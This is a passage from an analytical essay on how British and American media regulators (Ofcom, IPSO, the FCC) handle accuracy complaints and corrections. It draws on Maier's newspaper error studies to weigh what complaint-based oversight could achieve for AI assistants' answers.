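A single programme or article often dominates the complaint totals. ITV accounted for 72% of the complaints Ofcom received between January and August 2025, according to Walsh, Perkins and Modell's *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show*. Over half of the ITV complaints concerned the dating show Love Island, and Ofcom rejected them all. IPSO received 38,658 complaints in 2022, and its *Annual Report 2024* attributes 25,100 of them to one Sun column about the Duchess of Sussex. IPSO ruled against the column for discrimination, but the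 complaints about it, the most in IPSO's history, counted as only one breach and so lowered the proportion of complaints that succeeded.

Counting cases removes much of this distortion. Complaints to Ofcom fell by 63% between 2021/22 and 2022/23, but the number of cases fell by only 27%. Even the number of breaches is a poor guide to standards, because it depends on how much the regulator chooses to investigate. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* records 57 completed investigations and 33 breaches. The following year, Ofcom completed 25 investigations and found 14 breaches. It found a breach in a little over half of its investigations in both years, so the number of breaches fell because it completed fewer investigations.

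One error can also cause several breaches. In January 2025 the Telegraph's front page claimed, based on a faulty calculation, that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. The Telegraph repeated the claim in a comment piece and the Daily Mail reused it online, leading to three upheld complaints.

Complaint totals are about to become even less reliable. In May 2026, IPSO received nearly 25,000 accuracy complaints about coverage of Misan Harriman, the chairman of London's Southbank Centre, almost four times as many complaints as it received in all of 2025 (Ponsford, 2026, *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over 'AI-generated' Misan Harriman complaints*). They came through a website that writes complaint letters with one click. IPSO suspects that AI wrote many of them, and some of the people named as complainants objected that they had not agreed to share their data with IPSO.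 Anyone can complain about a published article, but a complaint about an AI assistant's answer should match a stored record of that answer, so the provider's software could quickly set aside complaints that don't.

Ofcom apparently has no better measure of its own. In 2026, someone filed a freedom of information request for any internal summary of recurring problems in news and current affairs at the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Sky News and GB News. Ofcom replied that August that it had been unable to locate any (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

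### The errors nobody reports

To find out how often newspapers are wrong, a researcher has to look for errors without waiting for complaints. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the American journalism scholar Scott Maier sent 4,800 articles from 14 US newspapers to people who had featured in them as sources and asked what was wrong. He got usable answers on 3,287. The sources found errors in 61% of the stories, with an average of 1.36 errors per story, according to Jonathan Stray, who writes about journalism and technology.

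The 61% figure includes what Maier called subjective errors, such as exaggeration or missing context. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl point out that nearly half of the stories contained a factual error. That is the better figure to remember, though it also includes trivial slips, such as a wrong age or job title.

In a follow-up study, Maier checked whether newspapers corrected their errors. According to Jack Shafer's article in Slate, about 69% of 3,600 sources replied, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, less than 2%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* adds that 130 of the sources had asked for a correction, but only four corrections appeared.

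The exact figures are uncertain because Maier relied on the sources to identify errors, and some of them may have been mistaken or simply disliked the story. Sources with a grievance may also have been more likely to return the questionnaire. But even if every source who didn't reply had found no errors, 34% of the stories would still have contained a factual error. This is fairly strong evidence that most errors in those newspapers went uncorrected, and weaker evidence about how serious they were.

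The EBU's study of assistants, in which journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers, had no human comparison, and Maier's study is the closest available substitute. We can't conclude that assistants are more accurate than newspapers were, because Maier's sources counted small errors. They had also witnessed or taken part in the events, so they could spot mistakes that a journalist rating an assistant's answer would miss.

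The American newspapers answered to no accuracy regulator. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the survey in Switzerland, which has a press council, and in Italy, where an order of journalists can discipline its members. Sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States. This is only mild evidence against regulation, because newspapers and the habits of people filling in questionnaires differ between countries in many other ways.

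NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen* describes a Kent State University survey of people who had appeared in local television news in Cleveland. Respondents found most facts fairly accurate but were much more critical of the stories' overall accuracy. A regulator that checked only names and dates would have missed their main objection.

### What this means for waiting for complaints

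Suppose that someone reports a share $r$ of all errors, and that a share $a$ of the reports lead to a correction. The share of errors corrected through complaints is

$$c = r \times a$$

In Maier's follow-up, $r$ was 130 out of 1,220, or 11%, and $a$ was four out of 130, or 3%, so complaints from these sources fixed about 0.3% of the flawed stories. The other 19 corrections must have come about some other way. A strict regulator could have raised $a$ to 100% by ordering a correction after every complaint, but 89% of the flawed stories would have stayed the same. These complainants were also unusually well placed to spot errors because they knew the facts at first hand, whereas people usually ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer.

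An assistant's errors differ from a newspaper's in one helpful way, though. If it gives many people the same wrong answer, only one of them has to report it for the provider to correct it for everybody. If $n$ people receive the error and each independently reports it with probability $r$, the chance of at least one report is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If one person in 10,000 complains, an error that reaches 20,000 people has an 86% chance of producing a complaint. A wrong polling date that reaches 4,000 people has a 33% chance, and a false prison sentence that reaches six people has a 0.06% chance. Complaints are therefore a reasonable way to discover widespread errors if the provider can wait for them, but they will almost never reveal a false accusation that only a few people see. This is the most useful result of the media research for anyone designing an accuracy duty, because it depends on how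 rarely people complain and not on anything specific to newspapers.

Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) reports that Maier concluded that inviting corrections and printing them in a predictable place was not enough. In *Let's Talk*, his own account in Nieman Reports, he suggests that journalists don't realise how many mistakes they make. AI companies have less excuse, because they can test their assistants on thousands of questions a day.

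### Whether IPSO improved corrections

The best evidence that a British regulator changed newspapers' behaviour concerns corrections. In research that IPSO (2024) commissioned and summarised, the University of Sheffield compared 17 newspapers in 2011, under IPSO's predecessor, with the same papers in 2016. Printed corrections rose from 281 to 564, and the median delay fell from six days to three. Fewer than half of the papers had a regular corrections column in 2011, but 14 of the 17 did in 2016.

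This looks like a real improvement, but it is hard to credit IPSO with all of it. The phone-hacking scandal and the Leveson Inquiry came between the two dates and gave editors good reason to improve their procedures, whoever regulated them. The summary doesn't compare these newspapers with any outside IPSO. Corrections could also have doubled because newspapers made more mistakes, although it seems more likely that they admitted more of them.

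*The Independent Press Standards Organisation and accuracy* (Dagoula, Katsirea and Harrison, 2025) reports that the four national newspapers it examined published 441 corrections in 2016. Only 16 were linked to an IPSO ruling or a settlement IPSO mediated, and in two of those cases the Times had corrected the story before IPSO ruled.

| Newspaper | Corrections in 2016 | Linked to IPSO | Took more than 28 days |
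|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | 294 | 2 | About 5% |
| Daily Mail | 78 | 5 | 28% |
| Daily Telegraph | 36 | 3 | About 25% |
| The Sun | 33 | 6 | 50% |

One of the Times's staff told the researchers that the paper runs about 500 corrections a year, many of them for small points that don't break the Editors' Code. Its ninefold lead over the Sun in corrections therefore doesn't mean it was nine times as inaccurate. If the two Sheffield studies counted the same corrections, the Times supplied more than half of the 564, and it printed 85% of its own within a week. Much of the three-day median may therefore reflect one newspaper's habits. The Sun, under the same code and regulator, took 172 days to withdraw a false story that the hypnotist Paul McKenna had been drunk and abusive on a flight.

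IPSO may still have had an effect that doesn't appear in the table, because editors might correct an error quickly to avoid an investigation. The Telegraph introduced its page-two corrections column and central complaints process only after IPSO began work. Dagoula and colleagues concluded that IPSO had made complaints handling more systematic but that "more needs to be done". That seems fair, since there is moderate evidence that IPSO improved complaints handling but no evidence either way on whether its members now make fewer errors.

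### Verdicts on IPSO

IPSO's critics and its own reviewers disagree sharply. The Press Recognition Panel calls it a "de facto trade body" that expects too much of individual complainants, has never used its strongest powers and can't make a publisher apologise. The panel also objects to a recent change that lets IPSO reject more complaints without writing to explain why. The Pilling Review of 2016 found "early achievement, promise and commitment", and the Jeffrey Review of 2023 found that IPSO was "well-led and managed" and had "influenced the industry for the better".

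The panel and the reviewers all have interests to consider, since the panel wants publishers to join a regulator that it recognises, and IPSO set up both of the favourable reviews. But they are mostly judging different things. The reviewers asked whether IPSO is independent and competently run. The panel asks whether it deters bad behaviour and gets redress for the public, which even an independent, competently run organisation could fail to do.

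IPSO first reported how long complaints take in its annual report for 2022, after the Jeffrey Review and eight years after IPSO opened. A regulator of AI assistants should publish such figures from its first year, including how many complainants give up at each stage, because critics and supporters can't argue sensibly without them.

### Trust in broadcast news

Supporters of regulation often point out that people trust television news more than newspapers or social media. In the Reuters Institute's recent British surveys, about six in ten people say they trust BBC News, and fewer than two in ten trust the Sun. Ofcom enforces an accuracy rule against the BBC, and IPSO handles complaints about the Sun, but Ofcom may not be the reason for the difference in trust.

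The other outlets in those surveys don't fit this explanation. GB News has to follow the same Ofcom accuracy rule as ITV News, but far fewer people trust it, about three in ten. The Financial Times and the Guardian have no outside regulator, yet about half of the public trusts them, a far higher share than for most of the tabloids in IPSO. Broadcasters also differ from newspapers in much more than regulation. The BBC has public funding and a century of history, and due impartiality requires television news to avoid the open partisanship that puts off half of a newspaper's potential readers.

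Trust is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because people can trust a source that is often wrong. Li and colleagues describe this danger with AI assistants. The trust figures are very weak evidence that accuracy rules work, and a regulator shouldn't judge its success by how much people trust assistants.

The UK regulator Ofcom is extending its enforcement powers to the BBC's online articles through a new code, which makes a much better study possible. Researchers could randomly sample those articles from before and after the code takes effect, do the same for news websites whose rules stay the same, and send all the articles to the people they mention to check for errors. If the share of articles with errors fell from 30% to 24% at the BBC and from 30% to 28% elsewhere, the code would have reduced it by about 4 percentage points, assuming nothing else changed at the BBC alone.

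### The end of the fairness doctrine

American radio is a rare before-and-after case, though for a different rule. Under the fairness doctrine, the FCC required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. The FCC's rule on personal attacks, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion*, grew out of this doctrine. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987, partly because it believed stations were avoiding controversy to escape complaints.

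In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found that news, talk and public affairs formats grew from about 7% of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. They concluded that the doctrine had discouraged the sort of programme it was supposed to promote.

The timing fits, but radio was changing in other ways in the same years. Music listeners were moving to FM for its better sound, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites made it cheap to distribute a national talk show, and Rush Limbaugh's programme began national syndication in 1988. AM stations might well have turned to talk even if the Fairness Doctrine had stayed. The study also measured the amount of informational radio, not its accuracy, and much talk radio was neither balanced nor careful with facts.

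So the study can't show that accuracy rules fail. It somewhat supports the narrower worry that rules lead speakers to avoid topics, since a station that had to find airtime for a reply each time it discussed abortion could save money by playing records instead. NewsGuard's figures on refusals and the tests by Kalai and colleagues are better evidence about abstention by assistants.

### What depends on newsrooms

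How well a newspaper corrects its errors depends partly on its staff. The Times employed a feedback editor for routine complaints and once ran a front-page correction of a wrong number that nobody had complained about, apparently because its staff thought readers deserved to know. The Editors' Code doesn't require that attitude, and the Sun's record shows how little the code achieves without it. A law can make an AI provider appoint someone to handle corrections, but that person might not have a journalist's pride in getting things right. The regulator would therefore have to check the provider's corrections against a sample of known errors.

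An editor whose paper prints an adverse ruling feels some embarrassment in front of colleagues and rivals, which may be why publishers obey IPSO even though it has never fined anyone. Engineers at an AI company probably wouldn't feel the same embarrassment about one wrong answer out of billions. They do care about public rankings of their models, so a published error rate might influence them more than a published ruling.

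Broadcasters also expect to deal with Ofcom again. To protect their licences, they employ compliance staff who read its decisions and adjust their advice, so 25 investigations a year can affect far more than 25 programmes. This effect may carry over quite well to AI assistants, since a handful of companies supply most of the answers people get from them, although compliance staff couldn't review each answer in advance.
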